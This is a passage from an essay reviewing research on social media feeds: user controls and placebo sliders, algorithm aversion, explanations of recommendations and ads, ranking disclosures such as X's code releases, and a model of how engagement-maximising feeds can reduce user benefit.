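Several of Fukuyama's critics argued that middleware would not stem toxic content and might intensify it. If people can choose their own filter, those who enjoy insults to the other party can choose one that shows them such insults. Fukuyama replied, without disputing this prediction, that it would be illegitimate to use public or private power to suppress such speech. The disagreement is largely about whether to accept more one-sided feeds in order to take decisions about political speech away from a few companies, and evidence about feeds can't settle that.

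Some evidence supports critics who worry that people who choose their own algorithms will see more of what they already agree with. In studies of Twitter and X, a feed built on users' stated preferences leaned further towards their own views than the ranked feed did, and so did the news in the chronological feed. However, many of Bluesky's feeds are about gardening, board games, art or novels, and choosing one of these is not a political choice.

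A middleware provider can also build in some resistance. By default, MySky gives equal weight to how likely a user is to engage with a post and how constructive the post is, based on qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect. Stray reports that re-ranked feeds of this kind reduced hostility between political camps in an earlier experiment. But MySky's users can turn the constructiveness setting down, and people who want hostile exchanges can choose another feed. Its designers can influence people who pick MySky and keep its default settings, but those people may need that influence least.

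## Whether control works by changing the feed or the feeling

Buttons, sliders, written instructions and a choice of algorithms all give users some control over what they see. Control might reduce hostility by improving recommendations, so that someone who asks for herons sees more herons, by making people feel less powerless whatever they see, or both. Comparing a working control with no control can't separate these effects, because a working control changes both the feed and the feeling. Fake controls and unnoticed changes to the feed could help separate them, because a fake control can change only the feeling and an unnoticed change affects only the feed.

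| Situation | If control works through the feed | If control works through the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| A working slider that the user notices | Less hostility | Less hostility |
| A fake slider that the user believes in | No change | Less hostility |
| A real change that the user asked for but doesn't notice | Less hostility | No change |

A single experiment could create all three situations. A service asks every user which topics they want less of. For each person, it then chooses at random whether to act on the answer and, separately, whether to tell them it has. Suppose satisfaction averages 3.0 out of 5 among people who get neither the change nor the message, 3.1 with only the message, 3.3 with only the change and 3.4 with both. The better feed would then add 0.3 points and the feeling of control 0.1. Because everyone answers the question, any comfort people take from answering is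 the same in all four groups.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Companies often change feeds without telling users. When Google's engineers trained a recommender on skips, enjoyment rose slightly even though users had not changed any settings, so a better feed can please people without any feeling of control. Most other evidence comes from studies in which people had a control or thought they had one.

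### Forecasts that people could adjust

The idea that a little control makes people accept an algorithm draws heavily on research on forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's tendency to avoid an algorithm they know to be imperfect, even when it outperforms a human forecaster. In the first of their five studies, 361 people took the role of an MBA admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. Three of the four randomly assigned groups first saw 15 forecasts alongside the true results. One group saw its own forecasts, one saw a statistical model's, and one saw both. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

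The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task, and 90–97% larger on the task of ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

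Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also chose the model when they knew nothing about its record. The aversion came with experience rather than from a general dislike of algorithms, which is discouraging for recommender systems because a feed makes visible mistakes every day.

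In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told people that a model's predictions of students' percentile scores in mathematics were off by 17.5 points on average, then varied how far people could adjust the predictions if they chose to use the model.

| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model, 288 people in a laboratory | Share who chose the model, 816 people online |
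|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |
| Move each by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Move each by up to 5 points | – | 71% |
| Move each by up to 2 points | – | 68% |

Moving every forecast two points in the right direction would cut the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5. Yet about as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two points as when they could adjust them by up to ten. In a third study of 818 people, those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use the model again, even after learning how well they had done. People were about as satisfied with limited adjustments as with unlimited ones.

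These results favour the view that control works by changing how people feel, with some reservations. Participants had real control and knew its limits. Being able to adjust the model led more of them to rely on it, which improved their forecasts. People were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them, so the preference was not specific to machines.

### A music recommender with and without control

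In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012) studied a system closer to a real feed. It recommended bands that a user's Facebook friends liked. It weighted each friend by how much their tastes overlapped with the user's, then scored each band by adding up the weights of the friends who liked it. If two friends with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 liked a band, it scored 0.9.

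The researchers assigned 267 people to six versions of a music recommender. Two versions let people adjust the weights of bands they already liked, two let them adjust the weights of their friends, and two had no controls. Afterwards, people saw either a plain list of ten recommendations or a diagram linking each one to the friends and bands behind it.

The diagram appeared after the software had chosen its recommendations, so it could not improve them. Even so, people who saw it were about 0.41 standard deviations more satisfied with the system. This is only indirect evidence about control, because the diagram explained the recommendations as well as making people feel more in control.

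The controls changed the recommendations, but people's ratings of the bands hardly moved. They averaged 3.27 stars without controls, 3.38 when people had adjusted their friends' weights and 3.15 when they had adjusted the bands' weights. Knijnenburg and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how the controls affected satisfaction. In this model, control made the system easier to understand, and people who understood it felt more in control. Feeling in control made them more satisfied, both directly and by improving their opinion of the recommendations.

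That path supports the feeling explanation, but only its starting point was randomly assigned. People answered the questions about understanding, control, quality and satisfaction together at the end, so the order of the steps is partly an assumption. Someone might well report having felt in control because they liked the ten bands. Participants who knew more about music also felt less in control but were more satisfied, so satisfaction does not always rise with the feeling of control.

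### A slider that shuffled the feed

For *The Illusion of Control*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested this more directly by giving people a Twitter feed with a popularity slider that, in one version, only randomised the posts. People were more satisfied when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The fake one raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, which is a large effect. When the feed did not match the setting, users often took responsibility for the mismatch.

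In the same research, real controls on existing services had made little difference to satisfaction, so the fake slider's success seemed to be evidence that control works by giving users a feeling of control rather than by changing their feed.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers weakened that result. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 American adults, recruited from a random sample of households, browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a fake one or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was estimated at about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and was very unlikely to exceed 0.45.

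Hsu and colleagues also tested four possible reasons why a fake slider might please people:

| Possible reason | Who should be more satisfied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the slider to help | Those who use a slider, real or fake | Slightly more satisfied |
| People value having the option | Those who have a slider, even if they leave it alone | No more satisfied |
| Clicking is pleasant in itself | Those who press a button that only swaps the first two threads | No practical difference |
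| A shuffled feed is more interesting | Those who get a random order and no slider | No practical difference |

The expectation effect was small even among people who used the fake slider, which raised their estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Only 28% of the people who had it used it, which helps to explain why the average barely moved. Use is low outside the laboratory too. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reports that only 26% of people say they have ever used the settings that reduce sensitive content. Among those who knew about the settings but did not use them, 26% said they lacked the time, 14% found them too complex and 10% could not find them.

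The comparison between people who used the slider and people who didn't is also the weakest part of the experiment, because participants chose whether to use it. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for traits such as how much control people believe they have over their lives. Milli and co-authors (2021) checked this kind of adjustment against randomised experiments on online platforms. It performed badly, as did three other common methods, and in all cases but one the estimate pointed in the wrong direction.

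Further tests with 123 people using their own Twitter feeds also found almost no average gain. People who had a slider but left it alone felt more in control but were no more satisfied, much like the Facebook users in Eslami and colleagues' follow-up. Hsu and colleagues suggest that "in control" may mean either being able to change the feed or having changed it, and that only the second makes people like the feed more.

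Scrolling may explain the difference between the two slider experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues showed ten posts at a time, so moving even the fake slider brought up posts that people would not otherwise have seen. In the later experiment, people could scroll for more. If this is the reason, part of the original placebo effect came from a change in the feed, but nobody has tested that explanation.

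### Choice without any effect

Research on choice gives further reason to doubt that just any control will satisfy users. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win unless it really improved their odds. Psychologists had long believed that even choosing between identical lottery tickets had this effect. People have more reason to expect an effect from a slider than from a lottery ticket, because the slider's label describes one. Still, the experiments suggest that a choice with no real effect reassures people less than designers might hope.

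A fake control can make a feed seem worse. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed everyone the same posts from an invented platform and offered half of them a filter for toxic political content. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, as the feeling explanation predicts. But those who accepted it rated the posts more hostile than similar people who weren't offered it did. Alqabandi and colleagues think that the filter raised expectations, so people judged the posts more strictly, or that some people gave harsh ratings to teach the algorithm what they disliked.

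A company would conclude that the filter had worked if it surveyed these users about the platform, but that it had backfired if it asked them about individual posts. User hostility includes dislike of both the platform and its posts, so a control could improve people's opinion of a service while making them angrier about what it shows them.

### From a minute to a year

Predicting a student's score differs from using a feed in several ways. A forecast has a correct answer, whereas one person may hate a post that another enjoys. Participants in the forecasting studies could usually rely on their own forecasts instead of the algorithm's, but nobody can rank 1,700 candidate posts by hand. A two-point adjustment takes effect at once and is easy to check, while the effect of "Not interested" may be delayed, partial and hidden among other changes.

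Length of use may matter more. Participants in the laboratory forecasting study spent about 20 minutes on the task, and those in Hsu and colleagues' main experiment saw the feed for one minute. Someone who uses a feed every day has many more chances to find out that a control does nothing.

Suppose a user sees five football jokes a day and turns on a filter against them. A fake filter would leave all 35 jokes a week. In Mozilla's YouTube experiment, a single click of "Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, and a filter that weak would leave 31. Few people would notice the difference, so a weak control and a fake one should lose their users' confidence at about the same speed. A filter that removed 88%, as 40 clicks did for the automated YouTube accounts, would leave four, and the user would have good reason to keep feeling in control.

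If that is right, the feeling of control depends on the feed in the long run, even if a label is enough at first. The forecasting research supports this, since people lost confidence in a model once they saw its mistakes. But users who blame themselves when a slider fails may keep believing in it for longer. Neither slider experiment lasted long enough to settle this, and Hsu and colleagues call for studies over many sessions.

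Such a study would have to record both what changed in the feed and what users felt. Mozilla's button experiment recorded only the changes in the feed, while the slider experiments provided more evidence about satisfaction. With both kinds of record, a researcher could distinguish a control that makes users happier without reducing the number of football jokes they see from one that reduces the jokes without users noticing or complaining less. The study would also have to log the feeds of groups given fake controls, because a "placebo" that shuffles posts or brings up new ones changes the feed too.

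### Controls that soothe without working

If a fake slider made people feel better, a company might be tempted to offer one. Some fake controls are harmless, such as lift "close door" buttons that do nothing. The American Medical Association's guidelines prohibit giving patients placebos without their informed consent. Patients are less strict. In a 2013 survey that Hsu and colleagues cite, 76% thought a placebo acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help.

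That defence doesn't apply well to feeds. A placebo can relieve the pain a patient complained of, but a fake filter leaves the football jokes in the feed. The company also benefits from the deception, because it keeps its preferred ranking and receives fewer complaints. If users blame themselves when the filter fails, the deception shifts responsibility to them from the company that set the weights. Hsu and colleagues accept there may be rare exceptions, such as falsely telling someone who has scrolled through bad news for hours that there are no new posts.

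A setting that has some real effect can also give people false comfort. Facebook let users restrict their data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with outside apps that those friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement. Consumer law in the United States and the European Union already prohibits many misleading designs. The small effect that Hsu and colleagues found makes it harder to argue that a fake slider seriously harms users, but users would still be making decisions based on a false description.

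A company can mislead people in this way even with a real control, by giving it a tiny weight in the ranking formula and advertising it heavily.

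## Explaining recommendations and ranking

If users could see how much a control counts in the ranking formula, a company could not pass off a nearly useless one as powerful. Explanations might also reduce hostility that comes from not knowing how a feed works, because people would have less need to guess.

Platforms explain their feeds in two ways. An item explanation gives the reason a user was shown a particular post, video or advertisement, usually behind a link such as "Why am I seeing this?" A ranking disclosure describes how the service orders the whole feed. In the earlier example, where the joke about a rival football club outranked the neighbour's post about a heron, an item explanation for the joke might read "You replied to similar posts", while a ranking disclosure might state that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. The item explanation helps someone puzzled by one odd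 recommendation, but someone who suspects the company of promoting quarrels would learn more from the ranking disclosure.

### How software finds a reason

Suppose a feed ranks a new joke about a rival club first for a user who has liked many football match reports and written angry replies to three earlier jokes about rival clubs. Engineers can find out whether the likes or the replies put the joke first by deleting one part of the user's history, running the model again and seeing what changes.

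| History the model uses | Chance of a like (× 1) | Chance of a reply (× 10) | Chance of a hide (× −20) | Score of the joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Without the likes | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Without the angry replies | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The heron scores 0.21 throughout. The joke still ranks first without the likes, but it ranks below the heron without the replies. "Because you like football" is therefore true of this user but only plausible as an explanation, meaning that it sounds right. A faithful explanation reports the actual cause, which here would be "Because you replied to three posts like this one".

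Researchers have also built film explanations from a user's history. Those in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) each consisted of three items, and users rated them. Finding the right three takes a lot of computing, because a history of 100 items contains 161,700 possible sets of three. Deleting items can also miss a cause. If the user had written six angry replies and any three were enough to keep the joke on top, deleting three would change nothing, and the test would wrongly rule them all out as causes.

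A service can save money on explanations by matching a stock phrase to something in the user's record, or by training software to write a convincing sentence. Research on the second method has often used a weak test of whether the explanations are true. According to *FIRE* (2025), the dominant practice has been to treat users' reviews as the correct explanations and to score software by how much its wording overlaps with theirs. But a reviewer who praises a camera's battery is explaining why she likes the camera. The recommender may have picked it because people who bought the same tripod as the user also bought that camera, and software that learned to write like the reviewer would still praise the battery.

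*FIRE* proposes stricter requirements. An explanation should mention one of the user's preferences and a concrete feature of the item, and its tone should match the predicted rating, so that the system doesn't strongly praise a film it expects the user to give three stars. An explanation could meet these requirements and still name the wrong preference.

### Aims that conflict

A 2007 survey by Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff listed seven aims for explaining recommendations: showing how the system works, letting users correct it, earning their trust, helping them choose well, persuading them, saving them time and making the system more enjoyable. An explanation that serves one aim well can serve another badly. Krisztian Balog and Filip Radlinski (2020) proposed ways of measuring all seven in a paper subtitled *The Conflicting Goals of Explanations*.

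Of the aims an explanation can have, persuading people and helping them choose well conflict most obviously. Suppose a film site recommends a slow documentary about river fishing to 100 people, and 24 of them would enjoy it.

| Explanation | People who watch | People who enjoy it | People who wasted an evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nine out of ten viewers loved this" | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| "Slow and quiet, like two films you rated highly" | 30 | 24 | 6 |

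A site that judged explanations by views would pick the first, because it doubles views. The second leads people who would have been bored not to watch. Both explanations could be true, so checking them for accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference. The site would have to compare what people expected before watching with what they thought afterwards.

Surveys can measure some of these aims separately. In the film study, users rated from 1 to 5 how much an explanation convinced them to watch, helped them understand the system, increased their trust and made them happier about it. But people give such ratings before seeing the film. Someone who already feels manipulated by a recommender has particular reason to care which aim the company chose, because a persuasive explanation is another attempt to influence them.

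### What TikTok told accounts that never commented

TikTok added explanations to help people understand why it had recommended a video. The company's announcement, quoted in the blog post *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, describes a ranking based on "a combination of factors" from the user's activity.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested whether TikTok's explanations for its recommendations were accurate. They ran automated accounts and compared the explanations with what each account had done. One account had never commented on anything, yet the explanations for 34% of the videos recommended to it included "You commented on similar videos".

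The explanations also always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", which can't tell users why they got one video rather than another. These reasons may still be true. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues summarise earlier research showing that TikTok bases only 30–50% of videos on the user's interests and interactions. Popularity may be the real reason for many of the others, but a truthful explanation of those videos wouldn't also cite comments the user never made.

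The reason was false even if TikTok ignores some actions by automated accounts, because this account had not commented. It could be a stock phrase triggered by something else, such as the behaviour of similar users, but the audit can't show how TikTok generates the text. TikTok may have corrected the error since 2024.

When Mosnar and colleagues tested TikTok again in early 2025, watching a video affected later recommendations more than liking or following did, and the effect grew when accounts watched for longer or more than once. An explanation that cites a user's comments on similar videos might therefore mislead, even if the user did comment on them, when the main cause was how long they had watched. "You watched four videos like this to the end" would probably be more accurate, but users who already fear that the service is monitoring them would probably like it less. *TikTok and the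 Art of Personalization* (2024) proposes a way to model why a feed contains particular items, which could allow more precise explanations than TikTok's.

Users seem to find existing explanations acceptable. *Understanding the "Why"* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) showed 120 people examples of explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants were generally satisfied with them, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclosed how their algorithms work. Prior knowledge of algorithms affected ratings more than the platform or the style of explanation did. Since the examples did not concern participants' own feeds, nobody could notice that an explanation was false, so TikTok's invented comments might have scored well.

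### Advertisements and unwelcome data

A faithful explanation is also risky, because it may reveal something people object to. The best evidence comes from advertising experiments by Kim, Barasz and John, reported in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2018).

Kim and colleagues began by asking 149 people to rate the acceptability of 30 ways of using personal data to choose Facebook advertisements, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two distinctions explained most of the differences in the ratings. People found it more acceptable for a site to use what they did on that site (4.58) than elsewhere (3.05), and more acceptable to use facts they had stated (4.08) than facts the company had inferred (3.11). The researchers compare this with friendship. A woman may tell two friends that she is trying to lose weight, but she would be annoyed if one told the other, or if a friend she hadn't told guessed it aloud.

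The next two experiments, with 449 and 348 people, randomly varied the reason shown beside an advertisement. Participants first browsed films within the survey, browsed films on a separate site, or filled in a shopper profile. They then rated their interest in the shop from 1 to 7.

| Reason beside the advertisement | Interest in an online bookshop | Interest in an online art gallery |
|---|---|---|
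| None | 3.87 | 2.96 |
| Data people accept (clicks on this site; facts they had stated) | 3.56 | 3.10 |
| Data people resent (clicks on another site; facts the company inferred) | 2.83 | 2.52 |

The resented reasons significantly reduced interest compared with giving no reason, while the accepted ones made no significant difference. People who saw the resented reasons also gave more weight to privacy. In separate tests, people expected the advertisements to suit them equally well whichever reason they read, so the fall in interest seems to come from how the company got the data.

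In a fourth study, Facebook users looked up the official reason for the first advertisement in their own feeds. Users were more interested in the advertisement when the reason was more acceptable, but only if their trust in Facebook was above about 3.6 out of 7. This result is weaker because the study did not assign reasons at random, and advertisers who use acceptable data may make better advertisements. If it holds, reassuring explanations have the least effect on people who already distrust the platform.

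In two field experiments on shopping sites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points, researchers changed only the heading above a list of recommended products.

| Heading in place of "Recommended" | Users | Chance of a click, before and after the change in wording | Seconds on the products' pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" | 9,079 | 9% → 10% | 6.35 → 8.52 |
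| "Recommended based on what you've shared with us" | 1,862 | 8% → 12% | 5.98 → 8.31 |

Each experiment showed the two versions of its heading to randomly chosen users at the same time. Spending on the recommended products rose in the first experiment and did not change significantly in the second. The new headings gave only reasons that people like, on sites that their members probably already trusted. Neither experiment tested a less welcome reason, such as "Recommended based on what we inferred about you".

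These results give companies a motive to disclose selectively. People accept a site using their clicks on that site but object to inference. A recommender needs both, because it uses what someone did in the app to infer what they would like next. A company could truthfully tell users that a recommendation is "based on your activity in the app" without mentioning the inference.

Facebook's explanations of its advertisements had a similar weakness, according to Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. Researchers found that the explanations gave users a wrong idea of how advertisers had targeted them. An advertiser could target people by a sensitive trait and add a common one, and the explanation might show only the common trait. The researchers built a tool, AdAnalyst, to give fuller explanations.

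Kim and colleagues placed their reasons next to the advertisements, whereas Facebook users had to click to see theirs, so most people would never see the unwelcome reason. None of these experiments measured hostility to a platform, which is not the same as less interest in a bookshop. The fall in interest may even mean that the explanation worked for users, because they learned something that mattered to them and acted on it.

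### Showing people what the feed left out

An explanation of how a whole feed works doesn't need a formula. In a 2015 study, Eslami and colleagues used a tool, FeedVis, that showed Facebook users the posts hidden from them and sorted their friends by the share of each friend's posts that appeared in the feed.

Of the 25 people who hadn't known about the filter, 15 were very surprised. One compared the experience to "waking up in 'the Matrix'". Eleven discovered that they had misjudged friends, including seven who had thought that a friend never posted. Of the 40 participants, 19 expressed dissatisfaction or anger, including some who had already known about the filter. Nine objected that it wasn't Facebook's place to decide, a complaint that better filtering wouldn't resolve.

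Most of the 30 participants who answered the follow-up months later were no less satisfied with the feed. One felt "less snubbed" when her posts got little response, because she had learned that many friends never saw them.

The six whose satisfaction fell had learned the same facts as the others, but they worried about what they were missing, and some trusted the feed less. One pointed out that the rules could change at any time. What they had learned was accurate, so their distrust did not come from a misunderstanding.

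Knowledge also changed what people did. Twenty-one of the 30 said they had started trying to influence their own feeds, 13 of them with settings they had never used before. Ten changed how they responded to friends' posts, some by liking more and others by liking less. A few began liking their own posts to make them more visible. If many people did that, Facebook would have to discount such likes in its ranking, and its disclosure would soon be out of date.

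This is the only one of these studies that checked whether people kept using the platform, and it offers very little evidence. Of the 30 participants who replied, one had stopped using Facebook. Ten others never replied, so between one and eleven had left. The only reward for replying was entry in a lottery for a $50 gift card, which may not have tempted someone who had already quit Facebook. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how many would have left anyway.

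### Some explanation, then too much

Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, tested different written explanations of Facebook's News Feed in an online experiment. According to reading notes on the paper at jzhao.xyz, the main distinction is between "how" explanations, which describe the system's reasoning and the data it uses, and "why" explanations, which give the motives behind the system without showing how it works.

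All the explanations made people more aware of how the feed worked and helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They were less useful for judging whether the feed's choices were correct, sensible or consistent, since readers can't tell from a general description of a formula whether it picked the right posts. Greater awareness doesn't imply less hostility, because someone who can now tell that a feed is biased might well like it less.

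René Kizilcec's experiment, *How Much Information?* (2016), measured trust directly, though in grading rather than in a feed. It grew out of an incident in a university class where students noticed that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. The instructor calmed them by promising a statistical correction, then upset them again by publishing both the original and the corrected grades.

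Kizilcec tried the same three levels of information in an online course where learners marked one another's essays. He randomly assigned 103 learners to see their grade alone, their grade with a paragraph on how software adjusted for harsh and careless markers, or all of that plus the original marks. They then rated their trust in the grading on the same page. The figures below are averages on a scale from 0 to 6. "Disappointed" learners had given themselves a grade more than two points higher than the one they received.

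| What learners saw | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among other learners |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the procedure and the original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among people who saw only their grade, those disappointed by it had much lower trust than the others. Explaining the grading procedure removed this difference, but showing the marks as well brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that the extra numbers may have confused people or drawn their attention away from the fair procedure and back to the unwelcome result.

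The results are less tidy than the usual summary, that some transparency builds trust and too much destroys it. Transparency had no significant effect on trust overall. It closed a 1.16-point gap in trust between disappointed learners and the others, and about 0.7 points of that came from disappointed learners trusting the grading more. The rest came from the others trusting it less, which may well be chance, since the six groups averaged 17 people each. One of the four questions in the trust score asked how well people understood their grade, so better understanding would raise the score even if nobody's confidence changed.

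The paragraph also had an advantage that few feeds could match, because it described a correction for bias that most learners would consider fair. An honest platform might instead write, "We put posts first if we think you will reply, because replies keep people here". That is also a procedural explanation, but a reader annoyed by the football joke might find it worse than no explanation.

Better understanding doesn't always affect trust. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* tested different explanations of a university admissions algorithm with 199 people. Interactive explanations and explanations that showed the algorithm's inner workings both improved understanding, but trust did not change with the kind of explanation or with how much people understood. Here too, the explanations covered a single decision rather than a feed that people use for years.

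### What outsiders learned from X's code

X's 2023 and 2026 code releases are the most detailed ranking disclosures from any large social network. The 2023 release revealed the ranking weights and the boost for paying subscribers, which outsiders would otherwise have had to infer or take on trust. Researchers could also look for the effects of the published rules in users' feeds, as Wang and colleagues did with news.

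The releases are much less useful for explaining a single post's rank, because X withheld some of the values its software uses. For example, it published only the default value, 0.75, of the factor that lowers the scores of strangers' posts. Suppose a friend's post scores 0.40 and a stranger's scores 0.50 before this adjustment. A factor of 0.75 lowers the stranger's score to 0.375, so the friend's post comes first. A factor of 0.85 lowers it only to 0.425, so the stranger's post comes first. The published code therefore isn't enough to determine which post X would show first.

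Studies of whether ordinary users noticed either release, or liked X more because of it, are hard to find. Comparing surveys from before and after March 2023 wouldn't settle the question, because Twitter had changed owners a few months earlier and changed its name a few months later. Most users probably heard about the code from journalists or from people who post for a living, and the latter have the strongest reason to read it. A writer who learns that a reply counts as much as 27 likes has an incentive to start arguments. Publishing the formula could therefore make the feed more irritating to people who have never heard of the release, unless the company also changes the weights, as X did with replies in August 2026.

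### Ranking statements and the small print

Platforms in the European Union must also set out their main ranking parameters in plain language, for readers who won't look at the code. They must give reasons for the parameters' relative importance, but they don't have to publish the numerical weights. Yet changing a weight can change the order of posts, as when cutting the weight of a reply from 10 to 5 put the heron above the football joke. A statement that the service "considers likes, replies and hides, and gives most weight to replies because they show interest" would be accurate at either weight.

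Users also have to find the statement. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) recorded 210 places where the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn explained or disclosed something about recommendations, advertisements or moderation. Finding an explanation typically took two steps in a post's menu, four in the settings and five in a documentation portal, where a ranking statement would usually appear.

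Explanations of recommendations were the hardest to find by chance. Only 9% appeared on the same screen as the recommendation, while 36% of explanations of advertisements appeared on the same screen as the advertisement. About 7% gave users information they could check, such as a history of their activity, and 2% offered a way to dispute the decision. Few stated how widely or for how long a user's choice of controls would apply.

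Guo and Wei catalogued what the apps displayed and did not test whether it was true or whether anyone read it. Still, someone is unlikely to take five steps to a page they don't know exists. Eslami and colleagues argued in 2015 that help pages fall short for this reason, and because they contain too little to educate the people who do find them. The apps' statements are probably more useful to regulators and researchers, who can compare them with what a platform does, as Mousavi and colleagues did with TikTok's item explanations.

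### Can explaining a disliked feed make things worse?

Smith and colleagues warn that transparency can put people off, citing the 2015 forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. But those experiments showed people a model's mistakes and did not test what happens when people learn how a model works and object to it.

Kim and colleagues' advertising experiments come closer, and they support the warning. People lost interest when they read about a practice they disliked, but not when they read about one they accepted, so the harm came from what the explanation revealed rather than from explaining itself. In Kizilcec's course the procedure seemed fair, and explaining it appears to have restored trust. The Facebook participants reacted well or badly depending on whether the truth was better or worse than what they had believed. Learning about the filter could reassure a woman who thought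 her friends were ignoring her, but it could upset a man who assumed he saw everything.

If this reading is right, explanations should help most where users falsely believe the system is worse than it is. They should do little for the people behind #RIPInstagram, who complained that a commercial algorithm ruled over them, because an accurate explanation would largely confirm their complaint. Smith and colleagues similarly conclude that transparency is more likely to build trust once the system fits users' needs. A company whose formula is objectionable would therefore have to change it before explaining it could help.

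Candour may also earn some goodwill, even when users dislike what they are told. The participant who left Facebook because she felt "lied to" was angry that it had neither shown her everything nor told her what it was doing. She might have stayed if Facebook had explained this early and plainly. The studies can't separate her objection to the filter from her objection to the secrecy, because she learned about both in the same afternoon.

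An experiment could separate them by telling some users about the filter when they join, letting others discover it later, and never mentioning it to a third group. Researchers would need to ask each person beforehand how they think the feed works, to tell good surprises from bad ones, and then check months later who still used the service. Rader and colleagues measured beliefs and judgements, Kizilcec measured trust within minutes, and the loyalty sites recorded clicks during a two-week trial, so none of this work can show whether explanations keep people on a service.

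TikTok may already have some data on whether explanations affect whether people keep using the app. It said it would introduce its video explanations "over the coming weeks", so some users got them before others. If the order was random, the company could compare how many people in the early and late groups kept using the app during those weeks. It could also compare people who opened an explanation that matched their behaviour with people whose explanation cited a comment they never made.

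## Satisfaction, time spent and retention

Some remedies lead people to spend less time on a service. The clearest example is the chronological feed, which substantially reduced use of Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Companies usually see this as a loss for users too, because people spend longer on things they like, but people also stay longer than they meant to.

### A user who wants two things

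*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this conflict mathematically. It compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl without thinking, and a host who concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it may make things worse.

In the model, every user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts first to each post, and if the post is tempting enough, the user scrolls on without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self chooses whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that it may get stuck there. Four numbers describe the feed and the user:

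- *v* is the value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth spent on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post tempts the impulsive self to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. Then it has had enough, but the user cannot leave until a post fails to tempt the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one wastes time worth W. Therefore:

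posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose each post takes a minute, v is 3 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Minutes per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| More tempting posts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 15 |
| Very tempting posts | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
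| Slightly more tempting still | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The feed with the most minutes gives its user almost no benefit, yet a company that looked only at minutes would choose it. The company would also see no difference between the two nine-minute feeds, although one is worth two and a half times as much to the user. In the last row, a visit would take 16.5 minutes and leave the user worse off by 1.5, so the reflective self stops opening the app. The company would see use climb steadily and then collapse, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain why heavy users suddenly quit.

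They assume that the company wants to make its users happy but mistakes long visits for satisfying ones. Objectives can therefore diverge even if the company is not greedy.

A remedy that turned the very tempting feed back into the starting feed would cut each visit from 14 minutes to 6 and raise the benefit from 1 to 9. Whether the company gains depends on how long users stay. Suppose someone visits once a day and would give up on the very tempting feed after 90 days, having spent 1,260 minutes there. On the starting feed they would take 210 days to reach that total, so a six-month experiment would still show less total time spent on the starting feed.

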